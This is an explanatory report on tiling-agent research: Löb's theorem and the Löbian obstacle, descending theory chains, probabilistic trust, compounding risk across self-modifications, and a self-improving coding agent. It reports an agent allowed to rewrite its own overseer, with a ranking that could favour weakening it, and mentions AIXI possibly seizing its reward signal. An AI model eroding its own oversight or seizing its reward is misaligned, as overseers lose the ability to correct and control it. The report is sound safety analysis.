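# What tiling-agent research was for: human understanding or AI capability, and whether it can be left to AI

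## Successor trust, tiling agents and the Löbian obstacle

Tiling-agent research is mathematical work in AI safety on how an agent can justifiably trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict. An agent is anything that chooses actions to reach a goal, and its successor is either another agent that it builds or the later version of itself that results from self-modification. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set the problem out formally in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), which grew out of workshops at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The name refers to the repeating tiles on a tessellated plane, to which Yudkowsky, in *Tiling agents theory*, compares agents that build successors very similar to themselves.

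### An agent that builds another agent

Suppose a program controls the sluice gates of a dam, and its goal is to keep the town downstream dry. It could write a better program with the same goal that might search faster or forecast rain more accurately, and hand over control of the gates. But a shared goal is not enough to justify this, because the successor's reasoning could still lead it to a disastrous action. Before handing over control, the original program has to conclude that whatever the successor does with the gates will keep the town dry.

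Self-modification is a special case of this, since a program that rewrites its own code is in effect building a successor and switching itself off. Textbook models of rational action don't allow for this because, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency*, they treat the agent as cleanly separate from its environment. A real program runs on a machine that is part of the world it acts on, so it can change its own code too. Demski and Garrabrant also describe the tiling problem as one in which an initial agent needs to trust a more capable successor.

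The difficulty arises because the successor is more capable than the system that builds it. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played far better chess than its programmers. They could not predict its move in every position, or they could have played those moves themselves and been just as strong. They still had good reason to expect it to win, because they had designed its search and knew what kind of position it was looking for.

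Yudkowsky and Herreshoff turned this into a requirement, which they called the Vingean principle after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge: an agent should approve a successor by abstract reasoning, without predicting its particular actions. A parent that works out each action in advance has already done the successor's thinking, so there is little point in building the successor. In their formalism, the parent may reason about "every action the successor might take", but not about a specific action it has already predicted. It may inspect the successor's wiring to verify that the motors move only when a valid proof comes in, but it may not simulate the successor to see what it does.

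### What the parent has to prove

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff worked with agents that act only on proofs, which is a precise idealisation. If parent and successor use the same axioms and rules of proof, the parent should be able to rely on the successor at least as much as it relies on itself. *Tiling Agents*, an entry on the LessWrong forum, defines trust in a deterministic logical system as a formal proof that whatever conclusions later agents reach will be true.

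Let T be the formal theory in which the agents prove things. A natural choice is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which is strong enough to express statements about programs and proofs by coding them as numbers. Let G be the statement that the goal comes about, and write □φ for "T contains a proof of φ". The agent's rule is that it takes an action b only if it has found a proof in T that b leads to G. (The 2013 criterion also lets through actions after which nothing of importance happens. Leaving that clause out changes nothing below.)

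The successor follows the same rule with the same T. By reading its code, the parent can prove this:

(1) For every action b, if the successor takes b, then □(b → G).

What the parent needs before it hands over is this:

(2) For every action b, if the successor takes b, then G.

To get from (1) to (2) it needs a bridge:

(3) For every action b, □(b → G) → (b → G).

In words, if there is a proof that opening the gates keeps the town dry, then opening the gates does keep the town dry. This looks harmless, and mathematicians who use PA take it for granted that its theorems are true. But the parent acts only on proofs in T, so it has to prove (3) inside T rather than assume it.

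The obstacle is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a theory T at least as strong as PA proves □φ → φ for some sentence φ, then T already proves φ. So the step from "a proof of φ exists" to "φ is true" is available only when T proves φ anyway, which makes the step unnecessary.

In the dam example, let φ be "opening every gate at the height of the flood keeps the town dry". If T proves the bridge for this φ, then by Löb's theorem T proves φ, whatever the facts about gates and floods. An agent whose theory supplied (3) for every action could prove that every action achieves the goal, including catastrophic ones, so its proofs would be useless for choosing what to do.

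The proof of Löb's theorem is short. Assume that T proves □φ → φ. By the kind of self-reference that Kurt Gödel introduced, there is a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if □L, then φ". Then:

1. T proves L → (□L → φ), by the construction of L.
2. Line 1 has a proof, so T proves that it has one. Provability carries over implications, and so T proves □L → (□□L → □φ).
3. T proves □L → □□L, because the existence of a proof is itself something a proof can establish.
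4. Lines 2 and 3 together give □L → □φ.
5. The assumption □φ → φ turns line 4 into □L → φ.
6. Line 5 is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
7. Since T proves L, it also proves □L.
8. Lines 5 and 7 give φ.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where φ is "0 = 1". Here □φ → φ means that T never proves 0 = 1, which is equivalent to T being consistent. If T proves its own consistency, it also proves 0 = 1.

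In the straightforward formalism, Löb's theorem prevents an agent that acts only on proofs from approving a successor that uses the same axioms. This is called the Löbian obstacle. It is surprising because nothing is wrong with the successor, which may be an exact copy of the parent. The parent would take each of the same actions itself if it found the same proof, but it cannot approve in advance a copy that would do so.

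This result depends on the Vingean principle. A parent would never need (3) if it simulated the successor to the end, saw which action it took and checked that action directly. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, similarly distinguishes permission to perform a particular action from general permission to delegate. To delegate, the first agent has to affirm that any judgement the second might make is correct, but it cannot affirm even the soundness of the reasoning it used before the modification. The problem is easier if the second agent cannot act independently. Weaver suggests that for a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its source code it may rewrite. That is a respectable engineering answer, but it excludes the most interesting case, in which the machine improves the part that decides what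 to do.

### The descending chain

The obvious repair is to use a stronger theory to prove that whatever T proves is true, since T cannot prove this about itself. PA+1 is PA with added axioms stating that whatever PA proves is true. PA+2 is PA+1 with added axioms stating that whatever PA+1 proves is true, and so on. Löb's theorem allows this because the axioms added at each step cover only proofs in the theory below.

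Because of the Löbian obstacle, a parent that reasons in PA+3 cannot approve a successor that acts on proofs in PA+3. It can approve one that uses PA+2 and trust its proofs, because the parent's axioms include the statement that PA+2's theorems are true. That successor can then approve one that uses PA+1, which can approve one that uses PA. The PA agent cannot approve a successor that uses PA. After three handovers, the line has reached PA, the theory every agent in it was supposed to be able to rely on, and any further successor would have to use a weaker theory.

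A larger starting number allows more handovers, so a line that starts with PA+1,000,000 lasts for a million of them. Starting from infinity does not remove the limit. The theory usually written PA+ω contains the axioms of every PA+n, but a PA+ω agent has to choose a particular n for its successor, and from then on the count runs down as before. Higher infinities do not help either. Mathematicians label these theories with ordinals, numbers that extend counting beyond the finite. Each successor's ordinal must be smaller than the last, and every descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

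A million handovers might be enough in practice. The other drawback begins at the first handover, since a weaker theory proves fewer things. The standard illustration is the hydra game. A hydra is a branching tree whose tips are heads. Each round, Hercules cuts off a head, and the hydra grows new copies of a part of what remains. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that Hercules always wins in the end, in whatever order he cuts, and that PA is too weak to prove this. For any given height, PA proves that Hercules beats every hydra of that height, but it does not prove the single statement that covers all heights. PA+1 proves that statement by combining the fact that PA proves each case with the axiom that what PA proves is true.

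An agent might have the goal of approving only programs that eventually halt. If it works in PA+1, it can approve a program that plays the game against a hydra of any size, but its successor, working in PA, cannot. The successor shares its parent's goal but is less capable in this respect, whereas self-improvement was meant to produce more capable agents.

The arrangement is also odd as an account of rationality. The PA+3 agent relies on PA+3 every time it acts, but it refuses to let a copy of itself do the same, though it has no evidence against the theory and would find none if it looked.

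### Ways round the obstacle

The obstacle arises in the straightforward formalism, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found less straightforward ones that avoid it. One construction starts from an endless tower of theories T0, T1, T2 and so on, in which each theory has the axiom that the theorems of the next one up are true. The naive form of this tower is inconsistent, even though no theory directly asserts that its own theorems are true. Because the theories are built alike, T0 can prove that any proof in T0 becomes a proof in T1 once every index goes up by one. T0 can then prove indirectly that its own theorems are true, which leads to a contradiction by Löb's theorem.

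To block the shift, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff attached a condition to the axiom at level n: the number n must not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard theory of sets much stronger than PA. If ZF is consistent, the condition holds at every level, and a finite calculation can confirm it at any particular one. But no theory in the tower can prove that it holds at all levels, so the shift fails. Every agent in the sequence can then justify the next, and none falls below a fixed level of mathematical strength. However, T0 proves that the condition fails at some level, so an agent that ran on T0 would believe that ZF is inconsistent, which nearly every mathematician considers false.

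The other construction, parametric polymorphism, adds to the theory a number k about which the agent knows nothing. If k is greater than zero, the agent may conclude from a successor's proof of a statement that the statement is true with k lowered by one. Someone reasoning outside the theory can see that k may be arbitrarily large, so the line of successors can continue for any number of steps. The agent itself never learns the value of k, and it is hard to say what k would represent in its model of the world.

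Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered both constructions as evidence that the obstacle is not absolute, not as plausible foundations for a rational agent. Weaver calls the constructions clever but of a "nonstandard flavor", which seems fair for a theory that works only by rejecting set theory. A more natural positive result came the following year, when Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares showed that certain proof-based agents can license similar successors in environments about which they can prove some basic, well-behaved properties. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares 2014) then showed that causal graphs, which are networks of variables linked by cause and effect, are one such environment if they have a specific structure.

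### Agents that reason with probabilities

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Naturalistic trust among AIs* objected that the whole difficulty may come from treating the theorem prover as certain, since both the Löbian argument and the proposed solution seem to fail if the prover has a tiny chance of error, as any real one would. The reply conceded that a real reasoner would have to use probabilities. However, nobody yet really understood, according to the reply, how to reason probabilistically about logical statements, where the answer already follows from the axioms but the reasoner has not worked it out.

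Stuart Armstrong made the suspicion precise in April 2013. He considered a system that assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities, and asked whether Löb's theorem has a counterpart when "T proves φ" is replaced with "the system gives φ a probability of at least 0.9". Line 3 of the proof above then no longer goes through cleanly. If the system gives L a probability of at least 0.9, it can be sure that this probability is above any figure short of 0.9, such as 0.899, but it can't be sure of the exact bound. The ordinary proof needs the two thresholds to match exactly, so any gap between them stops it.

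That alone would show only that one proof fails, but Armstrong also gave a counterexample to the theorem itself. If F is a contradiction, the system can prove that it gives F a probability below 0.01. It therefore proves the conditional "if the system gives F a probability of at least 0.5, then F is true", because the "if" part is false. A probabilistic version of Löb's theorem would then require the system to prove F, but the system proves that F is false. The same counterexample doesn't work for PA, because PA would first have to prove that it never proves a contradiction, and Gödel's second theorem rules that out for any consistent theory of this kind.

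So the obstacle does not carry over to probabilistic reasoners, but this does not show that probabilistic agents can trust their successors. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) observe in *Understanding Trust* that Armstrong removed the obstacle without proving a positive tiling result. When Yudkowsky presented the probabilistic approach in March 2013, in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, he noted that it still lacked a version of the theory that a computer could in principle run and a worked account of a self-modifying agent that uses it. Demski and colleagues sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, and Demski (2026), in *Understanding Trust Project Update*, reports a follow-up in which any action may disrupt the agent's own computation.

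### Trust, tiling and deferral

Because proofs are no longer central, trust needs a definition that does not depend on them. One agent trusts another if, given the chance, it does not prefer to modify the other. This definition covers both proof-based and probabilistic agents, and it applies to an agent's attitude to its own future self and to trust between people and machines. *Seeking Collaborators* (Demski, 2024) gives as one reason for the research the question of whether an AI will choose to interfere with human decisions.

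A property of an agent tiles when the agent is not motivated to change it in itself or its successors. The property may be a goal, a way of making decisions or a safety constraint. According to Demski, self-trust is the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modification, so the search for tiling results is mostly a search for conditions under which trust holds. Tiling alone does not guarantee a good outcome, because a harmful goal can tile as well as a harmless one. An agent whose goal is to flood a town, for example, will build successors with the same goal.

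An agent may trust its successor while the people who built the agent don't know whether they should. Demski's motivations for seeking tiling results include both finding conditions under which AI systems will want to preserve safety-relevant properties and understanding when people can justifiably trust AI systems.

This report uses "successor-trust theory" for the wider body of work on when an agent can trust its successors. Tiling-agent research is the main part of it. Much of the theory remains undone, and deferral is the policy of leaving it undone and expecting capable AI to work it out later. Whether deferral is sensible depends on what the theory is for. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff attached a disclaimer about their purpose to the 2013 paper, but there are still two views. On the obstacle view, the research matters because real self-modifying AI would face the problem and needs it solved.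 On the understanding view, it matters because people need the theory to judge whether a design deserves their trust.

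## Successor trust as an obstacle for self-modifying AI

The obstacle view is the prediction that an AI rewriting its own code will face the problem of trusting its successor, and that something will go wrong unless somebody has solved it first. People who hold this view can mean two different things by "go wrong".

On the strong form of the obstacle view, an AI without a solution cannot improve itself. On the weak form, it can improve itself but cannot keep its goals or safeguards through many changes. Suppose the program that controls the sluice gates has no solution. If the strong form is right, it never installs a better version of itself, so its rain forecasts never improve. If the weak form is right, its forecasts keep improving, but after enough rewrites it may no longer be trying to keep the town dry.

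If the strong form is right, tiling-agent research is capability research, because a solution would let AI systems improve when they otherwise could not. A cautious person might then prefer to leave the problem unsolved. If the weak form is right, AI becomes capable with or without a solution, but the solution affects whether it keeps its original goals.

The strong form is true of the proof-based agents in the straightforward formalism, which have to stay as they are or hand over to something weaker. But nobody has to build an agent like that, and people discussing the research said so from the start. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, invited comments on a draft of the paper. One commenter said that Löb's theorem has little bearing on humans, who are intelligent but don't rewrite themselves much. Someone replied that it does bear on Friendly AI, the group's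 term for an AI with goals that are good for humanity, but that "Nobody said you needed to solve the Lob problem to build an AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a machine that can handle roughly the range of problems people can). Yudkowsky's own claim in the post was the weak form, that anyone who can't answer the simple problems in the paper must be very far from building a *stable* self-modifying AI.

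Another commenter pointed out that nearly any form of learning changes the learner, so ordinary AI algorithms modify themselves all the time. If learning counts as self-modification, the strong form of the claim is already false. A reply drew a more useful line at agents that reason about their own future. Such an agent expects new evidence to change its beliefs, and it can consider whether its decisions will improve as a result or whether it should adjust how it learns. An ordinary learning algorithm never runs into the obstacle because it changes without evaluating whether its later self can be trusted. This lets its abilities grow but does not help preserve its goals.

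### The risk at each modification

Yudkowsky argued for the weak form on the grounds that risks add up. He wanted no single rewrite to bring its own sizeable "conditionally independent component" of the overall risk, meaning that even if every earlier change went well, the next should not add a significant new risk of disaster.

If each modification independently has the same risk p of failure, the probability that n modifications all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a risk of 0.001 per modification, the probability of at least one failure over 1,000 modifications is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Over 10,000 modifications, the probability of no failures is about 1 in 22,000.

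By the same formula, a billion modifications carry a total risk of about 1% if the risk of each is about 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion. Fallenstein gave this figure as sufficient in a 2013 MIRI interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*.

Testing cannot establish a number like that. By a standard rule in statistics, if n independent tests all pass, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that its failure rate is below 10⁻¹¹, a modification would have to pass 300 billion tests without a failure. At a thousand tests a second, this would take nearly ten years for each modification.

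Relying on tests assumes that they resemble the situations that matter. A commenter who replied to Fallenstein on LessWrong suggested that an agent could do without proofs by running each candidate successor in simulation and keeping the ones that behave well. This works for behaviour that shows up in the simulation. But in the interview, Fallenstein worried about a rewrite that an AI makes while it is still fairly weak, and whose consequences appear only after it has become superintelligent and spread through the solar system. The early AI cannot simulate those consequences, because it would need the resources of the later one.

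If the axioms used in a mathematical proof are true, every theorem proved from them is true. The axioms might be false, but unlike the risk of relying on tests, this risk does not grow with the number of modifications. Yudkowsky therefore cautiously suggested that something like mathematical reasoning may suit particular types of self-modification at some stages of development. He had in mind changes to the parts of the code that affect how the AI represents or interprets its goals, during the early period when the changes take place inside a computer chip, which is far more predictable than the world outside.

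A real chip is not perfectly predictable, since a cosmic ray can hit a transistor. Fallenstein proposed proving how the program behaves on an ideal computer, then using error correction and ordinary probability to account for how a real one differs. Muehlhauser raised the more serious difficulty that formal verification scales badly, because the computation becomes intractable and people need many hours to write a correct specification for a complicated system. Fallenstein expected future AI systems to manage such proofs, partly because someone could design them so that their intuitions about why code works would translate easily into formal proofs. The argument depends quite heavily on this hope about a kind of AI that does not exist yet. If proof is unavailable for the systems people actually build, the requirement still stands, but nobody knows how to meet it.

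### When the risks are not independent

The 63% figure assumes that the risks are independent, and one could object that real risks are not. Suppose an AI checks every rewrite with the same method, and there is a 1% chance that the method has a fatal flaw. A flawed method will eventually let a bad rewrite through, but if the method is sound, all the rewrites go well. The total risk is then at most 1%, however many rewrites the AI makes.

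This does not refute Yudkowsky, who was saying that a designer has to make sure the risks are not independent. Proof is one way to do that, because all the theorems share the same axioms and therefore the same risk. But it does mean that the calculation only gives a condition that a safe process has to meet, and leaves open whether a process much less strict than proof would meet it too. The weak form needs the further claim that ordinary methods of checking leave a fresh risk each time.

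The risk might also shrink with each step. One commenter noted that if the probabilities of failure are 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, the total stays below 2% however long the sequence runs. Someone replied by asking how the risks could drop off if they were statistically independent, but independent risks can differ in size. The stronger part of the reply was that something has to make the risks drop, such as people or lesser AIs solving the self-modifier's problems for it, and that this seemed implausible in the time available.

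Even a much slower decline would make a large difference. If the first modification has a 1% risk of failure, the second 1/2%, the third 1/3% and so on, a billion modifications carry a total risk of about 19%. Those are terrible odds for a civilisation, but far better than the near-certain failure that a constant 1% risk would produce. We can't determine by arithmetic whether the risk does in fact decline, because that depends on which of two effects is larger. A more capable successor should be better at checking its own changes, but the system it has to check is also more complicated.

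Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, proposed a more general way to control the total. He would first try a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its present value. Fallenstein worked out in the thread what this could mean for a self-modifying AI. Suppose the AI has a quality score between 0 and 1, where 0 stands for catastrophe and is permanent, and the AI only makes changes that do not lower the expected score. If the score starts at 0.99, the chance that it ever reaches 0 is at most 1%, however many changes the AI makes.

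This is because the score can never exceed 1, so its average at any later time cannot be larger than the probability that it is still above 0. If the average has not fallen below 0.99, this probability is at least 0.99. Individual steps may still be risky, provided that each risk comes with a large enough possible improvement to make up for it. An AI at 0.99 could take a 1% chance of disaster if success would raise its score to 1. After that it could take no further risks, because its score could not rise any higher to make up for them.

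Fallenstein objected that this redescribes the problem. Everyone wants a process with a good chance of never failing, and the martingale condition doesn't explain how to build one. Another commenter defended the redescription because it suggests things to try, such as a rule that the AI may take a risk only if it expects to learn something that will reduce later risks. Someone else asked where the statistical guarantees would come from, since many fail when the AI enters a new kind of situation. Fallenstein later told MIRI that the idea allows slightly larger risks in some circumstances, but that the AI would still need extreme confidence at most steps.

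That seems right, but the conclusion depends heavily on "most steps", and Fallenstein's own examples suggest that many steps are not dangerous. An AI might adopt an image-processing algorithm because experience shows that it works, since it can recover from a mistake. It should not treat the code that checks future rewrites in the same way. If only one in a million of a billion rewrites touches dangerous code, then 1,000 rewrites share the 1% total, and each can carry a risk of about one in 100,000. That limit is still strict, but it is a million times looser than 10⁻¹¹.

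A designer might go further and try to make the dangerous code impossible to change. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post sketched an AI with a fixed thinking algorithm, a fixed decision algorithm that contains the goal, and a database of beliefs that can change. The difficulty, which the commenter also noted, is that a goal only makes sense in terms of certain beliefs, and those can change. If the sluice-gate program revises what it means by "dry", the town may flood even though nobody has altered the program's goal.

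### A billion changes to an emulated mind

People learn, change their habits and revise their opinions without using formal proofs, and most seem to keep roughly the values they had. This looks like evidence against the weak form.

Fallenstein replied that people hardly modify themselves at all. A committed environmentalist may come to think environmentalism is misguided, but nobody becomes a "triangularist" who believes that all everyday tools must be triangular. Muehlhauser offered himself as an example. Moving from fundamentalist Christianity to scientific naturalism changed how he handled evidence and argument, but his brain kept using the same basic learning algorithms. We can therefore infer little from human stability about an agent that can redesign those algorithms.

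Fallenstein, posting as Benya, gave Steinhardt a thought experiment to find out where they disagreed. The exchange took place in the comments on the LessWrong post *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery* and is listed in *All of Benya's Comments + Replies*. In it, a whole-brain emulation of Steinhardt, a computer simulation detailed enough to think as he does, wants to become superintelligent while preserving its values, so that it can save the world. It tries to do this through billions of changes to itself, most of them small, and uses careful but imperfect human reasoning to decide which ones are safe.

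Fallenstein expected one of two outcomes. The emulation might make the billion changes and end up with very different values or stop functioning. Or it might think hard about how much confidence each change requires, realise that ordinary reasoning can't supply it, and decide against the changes. Fallenstein knew of no way for a person to become confident enough about most of the changes except by using formally verified proofs. A convincing case that the emulation could succeed without such proofs would have made Fallenstein more inclined to think that the Löbian obstacle matters less in practice.

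The thought experiment shows how the two forms of the obstacle view connect. The careless emulation improves and loses its values, as the weak form predicts. The careful one refuses to improve so that it can keep its values, and something like the strong form is then true of it. An AI that understands the risk and cares enough about its goals might also choose not to improve itself. The thought experiment is not evidence, though, because no one has an emulation to try it on, and a person who starts with Steinhardt's intuitions will imagine a better result.

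A commenter called V_V reached a similar point with a robot that bakes cakes. The robot's box also contains a red button that kills a puppy, and a safety module vetoes any plan that has more than a negligible chance of pressing it or whose effects the module can't predict. The robot is then allowed to rewrite its own code, with the same module vetting every rewrite. V_V asked whether the puppy is in danger or the robot is safe but unable to improve effectively. Benya chose safe but unable to improve, because nobody had designed the module with self-modification in mind. V_V wasn't satisfied and asked whether the module couldn't at least approve a harmless change, such as replacing a slow sorting algorithm with a faster one.

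Steinhardt suggested that an AI replace the part of its program that chooses actions only when it can verify the replacement. To make verification practical, the AI would divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups, and record a possible move from one group to another if any state in the first could lead to any state in the second. This simplified model overestimates what can happen, so a check that succeeds on it also holds for the original. Checking a finite model is a solved problem. The AI also would not have to verify every conceivable program, because it could pick replacements that are easy to reason about.

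Fallenstein thought this would work for one rewrite whose details the AI can inspect. A long line of successors is harder. The first AI builds the second, and so on down to the millionth, which works on principles the first cannot understand. Since the first can't check the millionth in detail, it has to rely on a general argument that each AI in the line builds only safe successors, so the millionth is safe too. That argument requires the first AI to trust its successors' reasoning, and the Löbian obstacle makes that trust hard to justify. The emulation would face the same problem if it kept an unmodified copy of itself to supervise the later versions, because the copy could not follow their reasoning.

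By the end of the exchange, Fallenstein and Steinhardt had narrowed their disagreement. Fallenstein guessed that Steinhardt believed in some form of reasoning, closer to the human kind than to logic, that would avoid Löb's theorem and still be safe enough for a self-modifying AI. Steinhardt said this was essentially right, with some hedges. Fallenstein thought such a method was possible but not very likely, and doubted that AI researchers would find it automatically.

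### Self-improvement without proofs

By 2025, engineers had tested a prediction of the strong form. Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) also rewrites itself, but it tests new versions on programming benchmarks instead of requiring a proof. Building it did not require solving the Löbian obstacle, because no version has to prove anything about the next.

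*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes another system of this type in enough detail to show why it works. The system consists of language models and code that gives them tools, instructions and the ability to call on one another. The same agent solves programming tasks and edits its own code, whereas in earlier work one agent improved another. In each round, the best version so far looks through an archive of earlier versions and their results, chooses an improvement and implements it. The new version is then tested and added to the archive.

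Over 15 rounds, the agent's score on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, rose from 17% to a best of 53%. The rounds cost about $7,000 in model fees. At first the agent could edit files only by overwriting them, but it soon wrote itself better editing tools. In the ninth round it added a tool for finding where a piece of code is defined.

The score fell from 44% in round 12 to 27% in round 13, then rose to 53% in round 14. Some of this variation is noise, because a score of 27% on 50 tasks has a standard error of about six percentage points. The arrangement also tolerates bad rewrites, because each round starts from the best version in the archive and a version that does badly doesn't write its successor. A failure therefore loses only one round, instead of ending the whole process as it did in the calculation that gave 63%.

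This is strong evidence against the strong form of the claim. The agent improved itself without a solution to the successor-trust problem and showed no sign of needing one. This sort of self-improvement could still stall at some higher level, and Robeyns and colleagues did find little improvement on difficult mathematics and science questions. They attributed this to the underlying models, which already did well by themselves and may have reasoned worse when the added code interrupted them. Neither explanation involves an agent being unable to approve its successor. As long as a test can identify the more capable version, an AI can keep getting more capable without knowing why the new version should replace the old one.

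This hardly counts against the weak form, because people and tests still select the successors. Robeyns and colleagues chose the benchmarks and decided what a good agent was. Their formula for ranking the versions gives half the weight to the benchmark score, a quarter to cost and a quarter to time. The agent doesn't have to preserve a goal from one version to the next, because the goal is in this formula, outside the agent. The language models also stayed the same through all 15 rounds, and so did any values or restraints they had from training. Other self-improving systems change the model's parameters. An article in Foom Magazine points out that the proposed methods differ so much technically that their safety is hard to analyse, and a reassuring result about one may be little evidence about another.

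One part of the experiment does resemble the situation that worried Yudkowsky. The first version included an overseer, a language model that checks on the agent every 30 seconds by default. If the agent gets stuck or strays from its task, the overseer can send it a message or, in serious cases, shut it down. Robeyns and colleagues let the agent rewrite the overseer along with everything else. The ranking formula has no term for keeping the overseer intact, so a version that weakened it and ran slightly faster with the same scores would rank higher. Selection by tests preserves a safeguard only if the tests measure it, or if removing it makes the agent worse at something they measure.

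Testing the safeguard would help only up to a point. If a version passes 50 out of 50 tests, one can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 6% of the time. That is good enough for choosing which agent should write the next round of code, because the archive still holds the old version. But the bound would have to be about six billion times lower to show a risk of 10⁻¹¹ for a change that nobody can undo.

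## Successor trust as something people need to understand

On the understanding view, successor trust matters even if self-modifying AIs get past the problem on their own or never notice it. The people deciding whether to switch on such an AI would still have no good explanation of why it should keep doing what they built it to do, and the point of the research is to give them one.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff hinted at this in the fifth footnote of their 2013 paper. They said they did not expect the Löbian obstacle to stop anyone from building AI, which rules out the strong form of the obstacle view as their motive. They also said their formalism would not suit a real AI, so readers should not treat the paper as a blueprint, but this leaves its purpose unclear.

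### Perfect chess on an unlimited computer

Yudkowsky answered with a comparison to chess in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A method for playing perfect chess with unlimited computing power is a long way from Deep Blue. But someone who can't describe even that method is confused about the rules of chess or about what a chess program has to compute, and has no hope of writing one for a real computer.

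The method for playing perfect chess starts from the present position and lists every legal move, every reply to each of them, and so on until every line of play has ended in checkmate or a draw. It then works backwards. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent, lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent, and otherwise a draw. No computer could finish this calculation, so Deep Blue looked only some way ahead and then estimated which side was better off. An engineer who knows the full method knows what that estimate should approximate, and can look for positions where it is likely to be wrong.

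Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, use chess to show that such knowledge is obvious only afterwards. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. He knew of Charles Babbage's calculating machine, in which each step follows necessarily from the one before. No chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board, so Poe concluded that only a thinking being could play. He lacked the idea of searching a tree of possible moves, which Claude Shannon described in 1950, and a faster machine would not have helped him without it.

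Yudkowsky allowed that the analogy with self-modifying AI might not hold. Soares and Fallenstein also granted that in many fields application came before theory, but they claimed that certain theoretical insights have to come first where mistakes can cost lives. Chess is also an easy example because its rules define winning, while the builders of the sluice-gate program would first have to work out what counts as a dry town.

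A commenter on Yudkowsky's post doubted that the 2013 model was the right one to start from. The commenter argued that one could as easily model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its own scoring of positions. If there are ten billion such models and no reason to prefer one, work on any of them will almost certainly be irrelevant. Someone replied that a paper on an economy that builds another economy while keeping its basic prices fixed would be interesting, because any formal attempt gives people something definite to criticise. The reply cited AIXI as a precedent. AIXI is an idealised agent with unlimited computing power that learns about its surroundings and maximises a reward. Once it had been formally described, people could say exactly what was wrong with it, such as that it might seize control of its own reward signal.

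The tiling formalism has already been useful in this way. In it, one part of an agent can suggest an action along with a proof, and another part only has to check the proof, because a valid proof stays valid whatever else the agent learns. A probability can change as the agent learns more. An argument can therefore raise the probability that an action will succeed by leaving out the evidence against it, so checking the argument is not enough. Someone who understands why the scheme works for proofs can see why it fails for probabilities, which is more useful to know than that self-modification is hard. This doesn't answer the commenter's question about priorities, though, since a dozen other starting points might have been just as instructive.

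### Reasoning that nobody designed

People wrote Deep Blue's search and its scoring of positions by hand, but most AI no longer works that way. In 2017, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a distinction that shows why this matters. She separated top-level reasoning, which a system's designers understand as an algorithm, from subsystem reasoning, which the top level produces and the designers don't, by default, understand as an algorithm.

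Taylor's first example was AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its top level includes a tree search, practice games against itself and gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network in small steps to improve its results. Textbooks explain all of these methods. The subsystem reasoning is whatever the trained network does when it suggests a move, which may include something like predicting consequences. Another example was a program that learns video games by keeping the strategies that score well and combining them into new ones. Its designers understand the selection process completely, but they can't learn from it how the successful strategies work.

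From this Taylor reconstructed the main argument behind MIRI's theoretical research. The first AI systems powerful enough to change the course of history will be good at choosing actions by their consequences. Ordinary AI development will not put that skill in the system's top level, so it will arise in a subsystem. That subsystem will probably have a goal that nobody chose, and a very capable system with such a goal could cause a catastrophe. The hope is that theorists can find a simple core of good reasoning that designers could put in the top level. Taylor added that this would not be enough, because someone would still have to direct the reasoning toward the right goal.

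Soares clarified in his comments that he did not think people had to understand good reasoning before they could build a highly capable AI. If he had, he would have been "less worried by a decent margin", since nobody could then build a powerful AI without that understanding. He expected that people could get very capable reasoning without understanding it, and that the resulting systems would be much harder to align, or make reliably pursue what people want. He thought people who did understand it would be better placed to build systems in which the important reasoning happens "in transparent boxes rather than black boxes."

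This is the clearest statement of the understanding view from anyone at MIRI, and it reverses the strong form of the obstacle view. Soares was worried because an unsolved theoretical problem does not keep AI weak. Taylor asked whether any highly capable system would at least have to contain the simple core somewhere, even if its designers didn't know it was there. Soares found that plausible but said his argument did not rest on it.

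There may be no simple core to find. Another participant in the discussion expected subsystems to become smarter than the top level, but thought they would be a pile of hacks with no simple, complete description. Taylor also pointed out that tree search already handles some uncertainty about unfinished calculations without a formal theory, so far without trouble. The link from good reasoning in general to MIRI's particular topics, such as decision theory, rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to argue for.

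One premise has held up well. Engineers understand the procedure that trains a large language model, but they understand much less about the trained network, which does nearly all the reasoning that makes the model useful. If the sluice-gate program were such a network, its engineers might see it still trying to keep the town dry after a hundred rewrites without knowing why. The premise about an unchosen goal is much less settled, because a network that learns from human writing learns a good deal about what people want.

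### Clearer concepts or a precise theory

Soares and Fallenstein say that to understand a system formally, people need to know precisely what problem it is meant to solve and why this particular system can be expected to solve it. People can work on the first part before a real system exists, but the second has to wait for one. For successor trust, the first part is an exact statement of what it would mean for a line of successors to stay trustworthy, and the second is an argument that an actual program will build such a line.

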